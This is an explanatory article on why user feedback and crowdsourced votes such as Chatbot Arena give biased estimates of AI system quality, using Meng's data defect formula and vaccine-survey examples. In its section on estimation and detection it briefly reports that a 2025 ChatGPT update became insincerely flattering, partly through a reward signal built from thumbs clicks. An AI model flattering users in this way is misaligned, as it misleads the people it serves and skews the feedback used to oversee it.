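# User Feedback as Evaluation Data for AI Systems: Unrepresentative Samples and Hard-to-Find Rare Failures

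## Kinds of user feedback and the two jobs they are given

User feedback is any judgement or report that users choose to give about an AI system, such as a thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer, a vote for one of two answers, or a bug report. Companies use it to help decide which version of a model to release, and researchers use it to rank models.

Most users give no feedback on most of their conversations. Those who do differ from the rest. They may be angrier, more enthusiastic or more expert, or they may ask about different things. Their average feedback can therefore differ from the experience of the whole user base, and collecting more responses from the same kinds of people does not correct this. A large user base also produces so many reports that an unusual one can go unread, even though it may be the only sign of a serious fault.

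### The channels

The most familiar channel is a pair of thumbs icons beside the answer. *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (Frik, Bernd and colleagues, 2026) examined 40 popular products with generative AI features and found some way of giving feedback in 32 of them. Any user of such a product can click in principle, but some products show the icons only when the user hovers over the answer or holds a finger on it, and some offered feedback on the web but not on the phone. Only the user's own reaction prompts the click. The developer receives a yes-or-no vote, often with a choice from a preset list of complaints and sometimes with a written comment. Nearly all the forms asked for negative feedback, and far fewer asked for positive feedback in the same detail. Microsoft warns in its design guidance for AI products that people with moderate views may not respond.

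In a side-by-side vote, the user reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. This avoids the problem that one person may rate an answer "good" when another would rate the same answer "fair". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave this reason in *Chatbot Arena* for choosing the format for their public website, where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models. Anyone can take part, and visitors come for free use of the latest models. The site keeps the prompt, both answers, the models' identities and the vote. Some chatbots also show ordinary users two answers to choose between during a conversation.

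An A/B test assigns users at random to two versions of a system and compares what the two groups do, such as how often they return or ask for an answer again. Because assignment is random, a difference larger than chance would produce comes from the versions and not from the people. Microsoft's guidance separates explicit feedback, which users give on purpose, from implicit feedback, which the system gathers from their actions. Most A/B measures are implicit, so they fall outside user feedback in the strict sense. Some developers may instead measure the share of thumbs-up clicks. The test then compares only the users who click in each group, and random assignment does not correct for the missing responses of those who do not.

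Bug reports come from users who think something has broken and take the trouble to describe it. A good report includes the conversation, the software version and what the user expected, so it gives far more information than a thumbs-up or thumbs-down but takes far more effort. Frik and colleagues watched 13 eBay users try out a prototype feedback tool on imagined problems. Those whose problem was an unhelpful answer readily turned to the thumbs buttons. Some of those with a technical fault or a potentially harmful answer skipped the buttons and searched the menus for a reporting option, and some expected to be able to tell the chatbot itself. A complaint typed to a chatbot is stored in the usage logs, the developer's record of conversations, but it may never reach anyone whose job is to read complaints.

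People also complain on forums and social media, outside the product's own feedback tools. Anyone can post a complaint, including people who have never used the product. They often post partly to reach an audience, and an absurd or alarming answer attracts more attention than a slightly wrong date. Developers who look for these complaints usually find a screenshot or a paraphrase, without the earlier part of the conversation and often without the model version.

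### How a Chatbot Arena vote becomes a ranking

The visitor writes a prompt. The site picks two models, sends the prompt to both and shows the answers side by side without naming the models. The visitor can then vote that the first answer is better, the second is better, the two tie, or both are bad. Anyone who cannot decide may keep chatting with the same pair before voting. The names appear only after the vote, and the site then draws new models for the next prompt, as Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* explains. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes cast while the models are still anonymous count towards the ranking.

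To turn these votes into a ranking, the site uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each AI model has one score, *s*, and the chance that model A beats model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_B − s_A))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of winning. Suppose A wins 60 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 75 of 100 against C. Only the differences between scores matter, so C's score can be set to 0. B's score must then be about 1.10, because 1 / (1 + e^(−1.10)) is 0.75, and A's must be about 0.41 higher, at 1.50. The formula gives A an 82% chance of beating C, even though nobody has voted on that pair. With many models and inconsistent votes, no set of scores fits perfectly. The site's software therefore looks for the scores that make the actual votes most probable.

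The formula makes the rough assumption that one number per model is enough. Data from Chiang and colleagues show how rough it is. They took 30 prompts from each of several topics and had a stronger model judge GPT-4 against Llama-2-70b, an open model of the time. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on programming games in Python and 53.3% of those on film recommendations. Its overall lead therefore depends on the prompt mix, meaning the proportions of different tasks, topics and languages in users' prompts. The lead would have been much smaller on a site where most visitors wanted film recommendations.

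Visitors can also declare a tie or mark both answers as bad. The usual rating systems count a tie as half a win for each side, which pulls the two ratings towards each other, as *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) describes. "Both are bad" is harder to score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, an edition of 128,287 released votes, codes it as zero, the same value as a loss. The difficulty is that the rating formula uses only the differences between models' scores, so adding ten points to every score would leave all the predicted chances unchanged. A Bradley-Terry ranking can therefore show that visitors prefer A to B, but not whether A's answers were any good.

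The site also does not show all pairs equally often, since it favours new and leading models. The calculation offsets this by giving more weight to votes on pairs that the site rarely draws. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy page, concludes that the scores "remain unbiased" however the site samples pairs. That claim covers which models are compared but not which people vote, because the site has no control over who votes.

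The top scores are close. For the week of 5–11 October 2026, *Arena 公布新一轮 AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a digest of the rankings by the Chinese news site IT之家, listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon first with 1525 ± 9 points and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 second with 1507 ± 8. If the points work as they do in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds, Gemini would win about 53 of every 100 votes against Claude. A modest skew in who votes or what they ask could therefore change the order.

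Chatbot Arena began in April 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, became a company called LMArena, and is now called Arena. It is funded by venture capital, and *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) put its valuation at $3.1 billion in October 2026. It earns its money by selling evaluations, and its customers include laboratories whose models it ranks. Chiang and colleagues counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. In mid-2026 the company's chief executive, Angelopoulos, claimed more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors in *$100M in eight months*. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) gave a much lower count that June, "more than 10 million" evaluations, so the vote total is best treated as the company's own figure. If the company's figures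 are right, users cast about 12 votes per 100 conversations. This is only a rough response rate (the share of conversations that yields feedback), because the site also has a plain chat mode without voting.

### Estimation and detection

Developers use this feedback for two jobs, estimation and detection. Estimation means measuring how good the system is for its users, for example what share of conversations go well or which of two models people would prefer. The result is a number about a target population, the full set of users and conversations that the evaluation is supposed to describe. Detection means finding out whether a particular fault exists, where a fault is one distinct underlying cause of bad behaviour. The result is a yes or no, ideally with a case that an engineer can examine. A team that charts its weekly thumbs-down rate is estimating, while a team member who opens the conversations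 behind those clicks to see what went wrong is doing detection with the same data.

A sample can be excellent for estimating how often conversations go well and close to useless for finding rare failures. Suppose 80% of a system's conversations go well, and a developer draws 1,000 conversations at random from the full set and has someone judge each one. The share judged good will usually be within two and a half percentage points of 80%, which is accurate enough for most decisions. But if a fault occurs in one conversation in a million, the sample has only about a one in a thousand chance of containing a case of it.

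Suppose one user reports that a chatbot calculated a child's dose of a medicine at ten times the right amount, and attaches the conversation. If the engineers can reproduce the error or find the exchange in the usage logs, they have confirmed that the fault exists, whether or not that user resembles other users. Confirming it can take work, since a chatbot may answer the same prompt differently on each attempt and people can fake screenshots. One report is enough for detection, but not for estimating the failure rate, the share of conversations in which the failure occurs.

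Fifty reports would not give the failure rate either. Suppose the system handled 10 million conversations over the period. If one in ten affected users sends a report, fifty reports point to about 500 cases. If one in ten thousand does, they point to 500,000 cases, or 5% of all conversations. The same fifty reports could therefore come from a rare fault or a widespread one. To estimate the failure rate, the developer needs to know what share of affected users send reports, which the reports alone don't show.

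Uneven response rates also affect the two jobs differently. If unhappy users write in more often than happy ones, the average rating will be too low, which makes estimation less accurate. The same imbalance helps detection, because the reports cluster where things went wrong, and an engineer who reads a hundred of them will find more faults than in a hundred random conversations. This benefit is limited to failures that users can recognise. Someone who asked about the dose because they did not know it may well click thumbs up on the wrong answer.

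Developers also train models on feedback. This treats the feedback as an estimate of what is good for users, so errors in the estimate carry over into the model's behaviour. Frik and colleagues note that OpenAI traced the insincere flattery of a 2025 ChatGPT update partly to a reward signal that used thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

### The case for user feedback

User feedback is still a useful source, partly because it is very cheap. When Chiang and colleagues had graduate students judge Arena comparisons carefully, looking up facts, each judgement took three to five minutes. At four minutes each, the 240,000 votes that the site had gathered by early 2024 would have taken 16,000 hours of skilled work. Visitors supplied the votes in return for free access to the models. Feedback also keeps arriving after release, whereas Frik and colleagues point out that audits and formal risk assessments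 cost too much to run continuously.

User feedback also comes from tasks that people bring themselves. A fixed test set contains only what its writers thought of, and its questions can leak into the training data of later models. A high score may then reflect memorization. Visitors to Chatbot Arena write their own prompts. An automated sorting of those prompts found about 600 topics, the largest of which made up only about 1% of the total. The conversations covered more than 100 languages, although 77% were in English. A test writer would be unlikely to think of all those topics, and unforeseen failures are most likely to turn up in areas nobody thought to test.

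The anonymous visitors' votes also matched expert judgments fairly well. Chiang and colleagues drew 160 comparisons between GPT-4-Turbo and one of two weaker models, and had the graduate students judge them without seeing the models' names. The visitors' votes agreed with the individual experts in 73% to 83% of cases. The experts agreed with each other in 79% to 90%, so much of the disagreement reflects questions on which careful people differ. Visitors gave GPT-4-Turbo 81% of the votes against the weaker Llama-2-13b, while the two experts gave it 89% and 87%. The paper attributes most of the gap between visitors and experts to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. The comparison tests how well visitors judge responses to the prompts they chose to write. It doesn't test whether those visitors and prompts resemble ordinary use, and Chiang and colleagues expected their users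 to be mainly hobbyists and researchers.

Frik and colleagues call user feedback a potentially "representative" means of monitoring AI systems. This is plausible in comparison with paid annotators working through assigned prompts, since users at least bring their own needs. But their study examined the design of feedback forms with eBay staff and a small group of eBay customers, and it did not compare people who give feedback with those who don't. Arena goes further, telling its visitors, "The more you vote, the more reliable and representative the leaderboard becomes." More votes do make the scores more reliable, in that they would change less if the same crowd voted again, but they make the leaderboard more representative only if the additional voters and their questions bring the crowd closer to the target population.

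## Why more feedback does not remove selection bias

Random sampling error is due to chance. A developer who draws 1,000 conversations at random may get slightly too many bad ones. The error shrinks as the sample grows, because unlucky draws in one direction tend to cancel those in the other, and a sample four times as large has on average half the error. Selection bias arises when the chance of entering the sample depends on what the developer wants to measure. If users respond more readily to bad conversations than to good ones, every batch of feedback contains too many bad conversations, and collecting more batches does not correct this.

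### How 10% becomes 25%

Suppose a chatbot handles 100 million conversations, and 10% of them go badly. Users respond to 3% of the bad conversations and 1% of the good ones, and everyone who responds judges the conversation correctly. The 10 million bad conversations yield 300,000 responses, and the 90 million good ones yield 900,000. Bad conversations make up a quarter of the 1.2 million responses, so a developer who treated the responses as representative would report a failure rate of 25%, two and a half times the true rate.

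Ten times the traffic would produce ten times as many responses of each kind, so the share would still be 25%. The only change would be a narrower confidence interval, the range an analyst reports as likely to contain the true value. The usual formula for this interval accounts only for random sampling error.

| Conversations | Responses | Share bad among responses | Usual 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
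| 1,000 | 12 | 25% | 0.5% to 49.5% |
| 100,000 | 1,200 | 25% | 22.5% to 27.5% |
| 100 million | 1.2 million | 25% | 24.9% to 25.1% |
| 1 billion | 12 million | 25% | 24.98% to 25.02% |

With 12 responses, the interval contains the true 10% but is too wide to be of much use. Increasing the number to 1,200 leaves the estimate exactly as wrong but makes it look far more certain, because the interval is now narrower and no longer contains the true value.

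The size of the error depends on the ratio between the two response rates. If *p* is the true share of bad conversations and *k* is the response rate for bad conversations divided by the rate for good ones, then

share bad among responses = kp / (kp + 1 − p)

The number of conversations does not appear in this formula. In the example, *k* is 3 and *p* is 0.1, which gives 0.3 / 1.2, or 25%. Expressed as odds, there is one bad conversation for every nine good ones overall and one for every three in the feedback, which is three times as high.

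A developer who knew *k* could divide the observed odds by it and recover the true 10%, but *k* cannot be calculated from the feedback. The developer has only two numbers, the counts of bad and good responses, and three unknowns: the true share and the two response rates. An observed share of 25% is consistent with a true share of 25% if users respond equally often to both kinds of conversation, about 3% if they respond ten times as often to bad ones, and 40% if they respond half as often to bad ones.

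More responses help if they bring the ratio between the response rates for bad and good conversations closer to 1. Suppose a question at the end of each chat brings in responses from a further 20% of both bad and good conversations. The rates rise to 23% for bad conversations and 21% for good ones, and the share of feedback from bad conversations falls to 10.8%, which is close to the true share. If the developer instead got the same kinds of users to click ten times as often, the rates would be 30% and 10%. The original traffic would then produce 12 million responses, but the estimate would stay at 25%.

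### Meng's identity

The statistician Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gave an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

sample average − true average = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here *f* is the share of the target population that responds, which is 1.2% in the example. The standard deviation σ measures how much the outcome varies between conversations. Meng calls ρ the data defect correlation. It is the correlation between responding and the outcome across all 100 million conversations, including those without feedback.

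To derive the formula, let R be 1 if a conversation drew a response and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the conversation was bad and 0 if it was good. The average of Y among conversations that drew a response equals the average of R × Y over all conversations, divided by *f*. Subtracting the true average of Y leaves the covariance of R and Y divided by *f*. The covariance is the correlation of R and Y times their standard deviations, and the standard deviation of R is √(f(1 − f)), so dividing by *f* gives the formula. The derivation does not depend on how people decide whether to respond, so the formula holds for any sample, provided that the recorded outcomes are true.

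In the example, 0.3% of all conversations are both bad and answered. If responding were unrelated to quality, the figure would be 10% of 1.2%, or 0.12%. The difference, 0.0018, is the covariance of R and Y. Dividing it by their standard deviations (0.109 for R and 0.3 for Y) gives a correlation of about 0.055. The middle factor is √(0.988 / 0.012), or about 9.07. Multiplying 0.055 by 9.07 and by 0.3 gives 0.15, which is the 15-point gap between the 10% of all conversations that are bad and the 25% of answered ones that are.

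The last factor, σ, reflects the difficulty of the problem. If every conversation were equally good, σ would be zero and a single piece of feedback would be enough. The middle factor reflects the quantity of data and depends on the share of conversations that receive feedback rather than the number that do. It falls to 1 when half of all conversations receive feedback and reaches zero only when all of them do.

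A higher response rate would reduce the error if ρ stayed fixed, but ρ rises when the same kinds of users click more. With ρ fixed at 0.055 and half of all conversations answered, the error would be only 1.7 points. In the case where both response rates went up tenfold, *f* rises to 12% and the middle factor falls from 9.07 to 2.71, but ρ rises from 0.055 to 0.185, so the error is still 15 points.

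A discussion on a statistics blog, *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021), accepts the common intuition that a 99% sample has almost no error, even if the sampling was somewhat biased. The missing 1% is too small to move the average far. This reasoning does not apply to a sample that is large but leaves out most of the population, as in the example, where 98.8% of conversations are missing.

Meng's formula also gives the effective sample size, which is the size of a simple random sample that would have the same average squared error as the feedback. A random sample of *n* conversations has an average squared error of about σ²/*n*. The feedback has a squared error of 0.15², or 0.0225, and σ² is 0.09, so *n* is 0.09/0.0225, or 4. The 1.2 million responses therefore estimate the share of bad conversations about as accurately as four conversations drawn at random and judged correctly. A random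 sample of 1,000 would typically be off by about one percentage point.

The figure of four applies only to estimating that share, and the 300,000 bad conversations among the responses are still useful for detecting failures. Meng insists that data quality always depends on what the data is used for.

The loss is this large because random sampling keeps ρ far below 0.055, even though most research would treat a correlation of 0.055 as negligible. In a population of N conversations, a random draw typically produces a correlation of about 1/√N in either direction, which is 0.0001 for 100 million. The invented users' correlation is about 550 times larger, so their error is about 550 times the typical error of a random sample of 1.2 million. With a billion conversations and the same correlation, it would be about 1,740 times. Meng calls this the Law of Large Populations: for a given ρ, the error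 relative to that of a random sample of equal size grows with the square root of the population.

Meng applied the formula to a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election, for which the official result gave the true value. The correlation for reporting a Trump vote was about −0.005, a tenth the strength of the one in the chatbot example. At that level, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as a random sample of 400. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) repeated the analysis for 2024, state by state. In small states such as Vermont and Wyoming, the poll's error on Trump's vote stayed within the range expected from chance. In the states with the biggest samples, such as California and Texas, it exceeded ten standard deviations. The errors on Harris's vote showed the same pattern less strongly.

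### Surveys of vaccine uptake

Election polls are unusual because they can eventually be checked against a full count. Vaccination surveys could be checked in a similar way, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) compiled the number of doses given. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) used that count to check three online surveys between January and May 2021. The largest, run by Carnegie Mellon University's Delphi group and Facebook, had about 250,000 responses a week. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse had about 75,000 per round, and a poll by the news site Axios and the polling firm Ipsos had about 1,000.

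By mid-May the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose by 17 percentage points and the Census survey by 14. The small Axios–Ipsos poll was 4.2 points too high. Bradley and colleagues calculated that the Facebook survey's effective sample size fell below 10 in April, more than 99.99% smaller than its number of weekly responses. The CDC's count was imperfect, but even if it was off by 5%, the Facebook survey's estimate was still at least 14 points too high.

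The surveys with narrower confidence intervals were less reliable. The Axios–Ipsos poll's intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds, while the Census survey's missed it in almost every round and the Facebook survey's were too narrow to see on the paper's chart. Bradley and colleagues use Meng's name for this pattern, the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves". A narrow interval makes the same error more harmful because it gives an official a reason to act on the number. Bradley and colleagues point out that in a state close to herd immunity, a 10-point error in the vaccination rate could be the difference between containment and exponential growth.

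Part of the error came from who answered. People without a college degree were less likely to be vaccinated, and the Facebook survey under-represented them by nearly 20 points even after its adjustments. The Census survey adjusted for education and race, but its estimate of vaccine uptake was still more than 10 points too high in late May, so correcting for the characteristics a survey records was not enough. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political allegiance and rural residence, which neither survey adjusted for, also mattered.

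Axios–Ipsos put more effort into recruitment. Ipsos invited people by post from a list of addresses and supplied tablets and internet access to those who had none at home. Only 21 respondents in one round came from this offline group, yet leaving them out would have raised the estimate by half a point. But a small sample did not by itself make a survey accurate, since two of three other small or medium-sized online surveys that the researchers checked also missed the official figure.

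The same Facebook survey also overestimated vaccination in India. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared it with a designed survey by the polling firm CVoter. The Facebook survey had a median of 25,000 responses and an average error of 37%, against 2,700 responses and 14% for CVoter.

Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), two designers of the Facebook survey, replied to an early version of the US study in *Big data, big problems*. They accepted that their survey overestimated vaccination but objected to blaming all of the error on who responded, since people may also misread a question or give the answer they think is expected. They imagine a perfectly random sample in which an intimidating interviewer makes everyone claim to be vaccinated. Applying Meng's formula to the total error would then give a large "correlation" without any selection. The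 surveys also worded the question differently. Axios–Ipsos asked whether people knew anyone with a vaccine and offered "Yes, I have received the vaccine" as one answer, which may have made it easier to admit to being unvaccinated. The objection is fair, so the effective sample size of the Facebook survey reflects its total error, not selection bias alone.

Reinhart and Tibshirani also showed how much the effective sample size depends on the question. Their survey was meant to track trends and compare places, so they asked how large a random sample would have to be to rank the 50 states by vaccination rate as accurately as the survey did. For 27 March 2021, close to the survey's worst date for this purpose, it would have needed nearly 4,000 people. By summer it would have needed 15,000 to 20,000, which is still a small fraction of 250,000 but far more than 10.

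### How often users of AI products respond

Published response rates for feedback buttons are scarce and vary widely. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) studied a coding assistant that Google's engineers use. They randomly sampled 372 regular users, who had about 6,300 conversations with it over nine weeks. The users clicked a thumbs button on 0.6% of turns and in about 2% of conversations. Nam and colleagues attribute these low rates to users' lack of motivation to interrupt their work.

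Visitors to BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the US public in 2022, gave feedback far more often. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions*, report that 31% of users gave at least one thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and that 19% of conversations included at least one. These users had come to try an experimental chatbot and had no work to interrupt. Their conversations were also long, averaging about 23 messages, so each visitor had many chances to click. The feedback rate per message was only about 4%.

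Xu and colleagues also measured the quality of the messages that nobody rated, which developers usually don't know. They had three paid workers judge each message in samples of rated and unrated messages, and used the majority judgment. The workers judged 17.5% of the unrated messages bad, compared with 10% of the messages that users had liked and 62% of those that users had marked as off topic.

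Weighting each category in these results by its size gives an estimate that about 32% of rated messages were bad, compared with about 18% of all messages. Users therefore rated about 6.8% of the bad messages and 3.3% of the good ones, which made them roughly twice as likely to rate a bad message as a good one. In the invented chatbot example, they were three times as likely. By Meng's formula, this selection bias gave the roughly 107,000 rated messages an effective sample size of about 8 for estimating the share of bad messages. The effective sample size would be the same even if the workers had judged every rated message and the developer had ignored the thumbs.

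The users' own ratings were further off, with a thumbs-down on about 52% of the messages they rated. Selection accounts for about 14 points of the 34-point gap between that and the workers' 18%. The other 20 points arose because users and workers judged the same messages differently. That is a problem with what a rating records, so it would remain even if everyone responded.

### The direction of the bias

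Developers can't treat feedback as a worst case, because it isn't always too negative. BlenderBot's users gave feedback more often on bad messages, which skewed it towards the negative, but a second kind of selection had the opposite effect. Xu and colleagues separated out "adversarial" conversations, in which a safety filter had flagged more than 5% of the messages. The chatbot did worse in these, and the people having them clicked the thumbs buttons less often, so the feedback under-represented a part of the traffic where quality was low.

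For other products, the direction of the bias is unknown. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's Claude, reports that 75.7% of thumbs ratings were positive in October 2024 and 73.4% in November. These ratings understated satisfaction if 90% of Claude's answers satisfied their readers in those months, and overstated it if only 60% did. The ratings alone can't show which is true. The study also warns that the people who click are a self-selected group and that the rates should not be compared directly with those from general traffic.

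The balance also depends on the channel. *WildFeedback* (2024) looked for satisfaction and dissatisfaction in what users typed in 148,715 conversations from the public WildChat collection, and found signs of dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and signs of satisfaction in 5,447. At Google, Nam and colleagues found negative sentiment in about 7% of turns and positive sentiment in about 1%. Their explanation is that a user who gets a poor answer has to write again to get a better one, whereas a user who gets a good answer can just leave. A user with nothing more to ask can still give a thumbs-up with one click, which may partly explain why Claude's thumbs ratings lean positive. These are different products with different users, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

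Strong opinions, both positive and negative, may also outnumber mild ones in feedback. Online shop reviews often include many five-star ratings, fewer one-star ratings and little in between. Part of that pattern may reflect buyers' real opinions, since people mostly buy things they expect to like. Microsoft raises the same concern about AI products, warning that people with moderate views may not respond.

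Suppose that 20% of a chatbot's users are delighted, 60% are content and 20% are annoyed, and that the delighted and the annoyed respond three times as often as the content. Each group then supplies a third of the responses. If the developer scores the groups as 3, 2 and 1, the average is 2 among both the responses and all users, because the extra responses from delighted users offset those from annoyed users. The feedback therefore gives the right average but overstates the share of annoyed users, at 33% instead of 20%.

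### Comparing versions

A common defence of biased data is that the bias stays the same from month to month, so changes can be trusted even if levels cannot. The Facebook survey team advised analysts to rely on this over short periods, and *Who's in Charge?* makes a similar argument when it treats trends in thumbs ratings of Claude as informative. Biased feedback would still be enough for a developer to compare two versions if the better one always received better feedback.

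This works if users' response habits stay the same. Suppose a new version of the invented chatbot reduces the share of bad conversations from 10% to 8%, and users still respond to 3% of bad conversations and 1% of good ones. The share of bad conversations in the feedback then falls from 25% to 20.7%. The feedback correctly shows an improvement, but it makes a drop of 2 points look like one of more than 4. The ratio between the two versions' odds of a bad conversation is still exact, because sampling through feedback multiplies both odds by three.

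Even in this favourable case the bias changes, from 15 points for the old version to 12.7 for the new one. Reinhart and Tibshirani show the same effect in a simple model of vaccination with two equal groups, where people in the second group are half as likely to be vaccinated and a quarter as likely to answer the survey. When 15% of the population is vaccinated, the survey estimates 18%. When 60% is vaccinated, it estimates 72%. The error grows from 3 points to 12 even though each group's response rate stays the same. Bradley and colleagues observed this kind of exaggeration in practice, since the large surveys overestimated the speed of the vaccine rollout as well as its level.

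The comparison fails if the new version changes who responds. Each row of the next table describes an invented version of the chatbot. In all of them, users respond to 1% of good conversations.

| Version | True share bad | Response rate for bad conversations | Share bad in feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10% | 3% | 25% |
| New, same habits | 8% | 3% | 20.7% |
| New, failures more annoying | 8% | 5% | 30.3% |
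| New, failures harder to notice | 12% | 1.5% | 17.0% |

In the third row, the new version looks worse even though it is better. In the last row, users overlook many of its mistakes, so it looks much better even though it is worse. Smaller changes in response rates can also mislead. If the response rate for bad conversations rose from 3% to a little over 3.8%, the feedback would show none of the improvement from 10% to 8%.

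Such a change could come from the interface. For example, a release that made hidden thumbs icons permanently visible would bring in feedback from people who had never noticed them. It could also come from users leaving. Nam and colleagues compared Google engineers who kept using the coding assistant with those who stopped, and found that those who stopped had tended to write more negative prompts in the preceding weeks, though the correlation was weak (0.15). If a bad release drives away its unhappiest users, the feedback can recover even if nothing is fixed.

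Feedback habits may also change as later users replace the first ones. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) reports early figures for the larger BlenderBot 3 model, with likes on 4.0% of turns and dislikes on about 3.0%. In the data Xu and colleagues analysed from the first three and a half months, likes and dislikes each appeared on about 2.2% of turns. The positive share of feedback fell from 57% to about half. The two sets are not strictly comparable, because the later data cover only users who agreed to share their conversations. Still, a developer looking only at likes and dislikes could have concluded that the chatbot had got worse.

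A bias can even change direction over time. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys of vaccination among adults under 60 with a benchmark. Seven of the eight surveys that began between February and June 2021 underestimated the vaccination rate, while at least 23 of the 26 that began later overestimated it. Anyone who assumed the bias was constant and compared an early underestimate with a later overestimate would have overstated the increase in vaccination by the sum of the two errors.

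An A/B test protects against changes in who uses the system, because those changes affect both versions equally. But users decide whether to give feedback after seeing the answer, so they may still be more likely to rate one version than the other. The last two rows of the table could therefore come from a perfectly randomised test.

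## How feedback givers, their prompts and test conditions differ from ordinary use

In an A/B test, the developer at least observes its own users working with its own product. Researchers comparing models from several companies usually can't do that, so they rely on crowdsourced evaluations, in which members of the public try models on a separate site and judge the answers, sometimes for pay. These evaluations can differ from ordinary use in who takes part, what they ask and the conditions in which they ask it, and correcting one difference doesn't correct the others.

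### The people

Chatbot Arena's visitors vote anonymously, so little is known about their age, country or occupation. The best clue to who they are is the language they use. English accounted for 77% of the conversations gathered by early 2024, but for only slightly more than half by mid-2025, according to LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*. The mix of voters therefore changed considerably in about 18 months. The only information about their expertise is the founders' expectation that most would be hobbyists and researchers.

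OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that 52% of ChatGPT users whose first names suggest a gender had typically feminine names in July 2025, up from 37% in January 2024. Nearly half of ChatGPT messages came from people under 26, according to The Hustle's *Most people use ChatGPT for ‘practical guidance’*.

A difference in age or nationality distorts a ranking only if the groups prefer different models. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, tested this in late 2023 with 1,500 people born in 75 countries. They recruited them through Prolific, which finds paid participants for studies. They designed the UK and US samples to match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Each of these samples had 300 people, according to a follow-up study, *PRISM-X* (2026). They used quotas to divide the remaining places about equally among the other regions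 of the world.

Each participant filled in a survey and then held six conversations. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The conversation then continued with the highest-rated model.

The rankings of the 21 models differed by region. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among US participants than overall, Llama-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. These were among the largest shifts, and chance probably explains part of them. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, they could hardly distinguish the ten best models, so a model could move several places in a small regional group by chance.

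Kirk and colleagues also simulated what happens when a small group picks one model for everybody. A model chosen by 100 US men tended to suit the US sample less well than one chosen by 100 people from the whole sample. But no choice could have pleased most people, since even the most popular model in the US sample came top in only 45% of the opening rounds in which it appeared.

In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), Petrova, Gordon and Blindow describe HUMAINE, a larger study in which 23,404 participants in the UK and US compared 28 models. All three researchers work for Prolific, which has a commercial interest in showing that carefully recruited samples matter. The researchers recruited 22 groups, defined by country together with age, ethnicity or political allegiance, and each group supplied 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons. Participants chose their own topic and sent the same messages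 to two unnamed models for at least three turns. They then picked the better model overall and on four qualities, or declared a tie. By early 2026 the public dataset had grown to 174,000 votes on 33 models, according to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026).

The analysis extends the Bradley-Terry formula by giving each AI model one general score, plus an adjustment for every age, ethnic and political group. The overall ranking weights these adjustments by each group's share of the census population.

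Model rankings varied most with age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In the UK, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which ranked first overall, did better with older participants.

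Ranks can exaggerate such differences. Petrova and colleagues found that many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable. When scores are that close, a small shift in votes can move a model several places. The age effect is harder to dismiss because it is about twice as large as the other two and the groups supplied similar numbers of comparisons.

Census weighting also makes a sample representative only of a country's population, which can differ from a product's users. It estimates what people in the UK and US would prefer on average, but young people send a disproportionate share of ChatGPT's messages. To learn which model suits that traffic, an analyst would have to give young people's liking for Magistral more weight than census weighting does.

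### The prompts

Even with better recruitment, participants' prompts may differ from those in ordinary use. Kirk and colleagues applied their ranking method to Chatbot Arena's data and found that OpenAI's GPT models ranked significantly lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena, while some open models, such as Zephyr-7B, ranked higher. PRISM's participants were more diverse, but the researchers also asked them to devote two thirds of their conversations to personal values or controversial subjects. Zephyr-7B did well in the controversial conversations and poorly in those where participants could ask about anything, so the prompts may explain much of its higher rank.

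LMArena published Chatbot Arena's prompt mix for spring and summer 2025. A language model labelled the prompts, and one prompt could have several labels, so the shares add up to about 134%. Coding applied to 25.8% of prompts, creative writing to 11.7% and maths to 6.9%. The label "hard prompt", which can apply to any topic, fitted 37.3%. LMArena counted only the first vote in each session, which stops a few very long sessions from dominating the figures.

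The main source on ordinary use is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had GPT-5 sort a representative sample of messages from ChatGPT's consumer plans, and did not read the messages themselves. The sample contained 1.58 million messages, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, a news summary. Practical guidance made up 28.3%, writing 28.1% and seeking information 21.3%. Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* reported that only 4.2% concerned computer programming.

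| | Chatbot Arena | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | First vote of each session | Message |
| Labels | Several possible | One topic |
| Coding | 25.8% | 4.2% |
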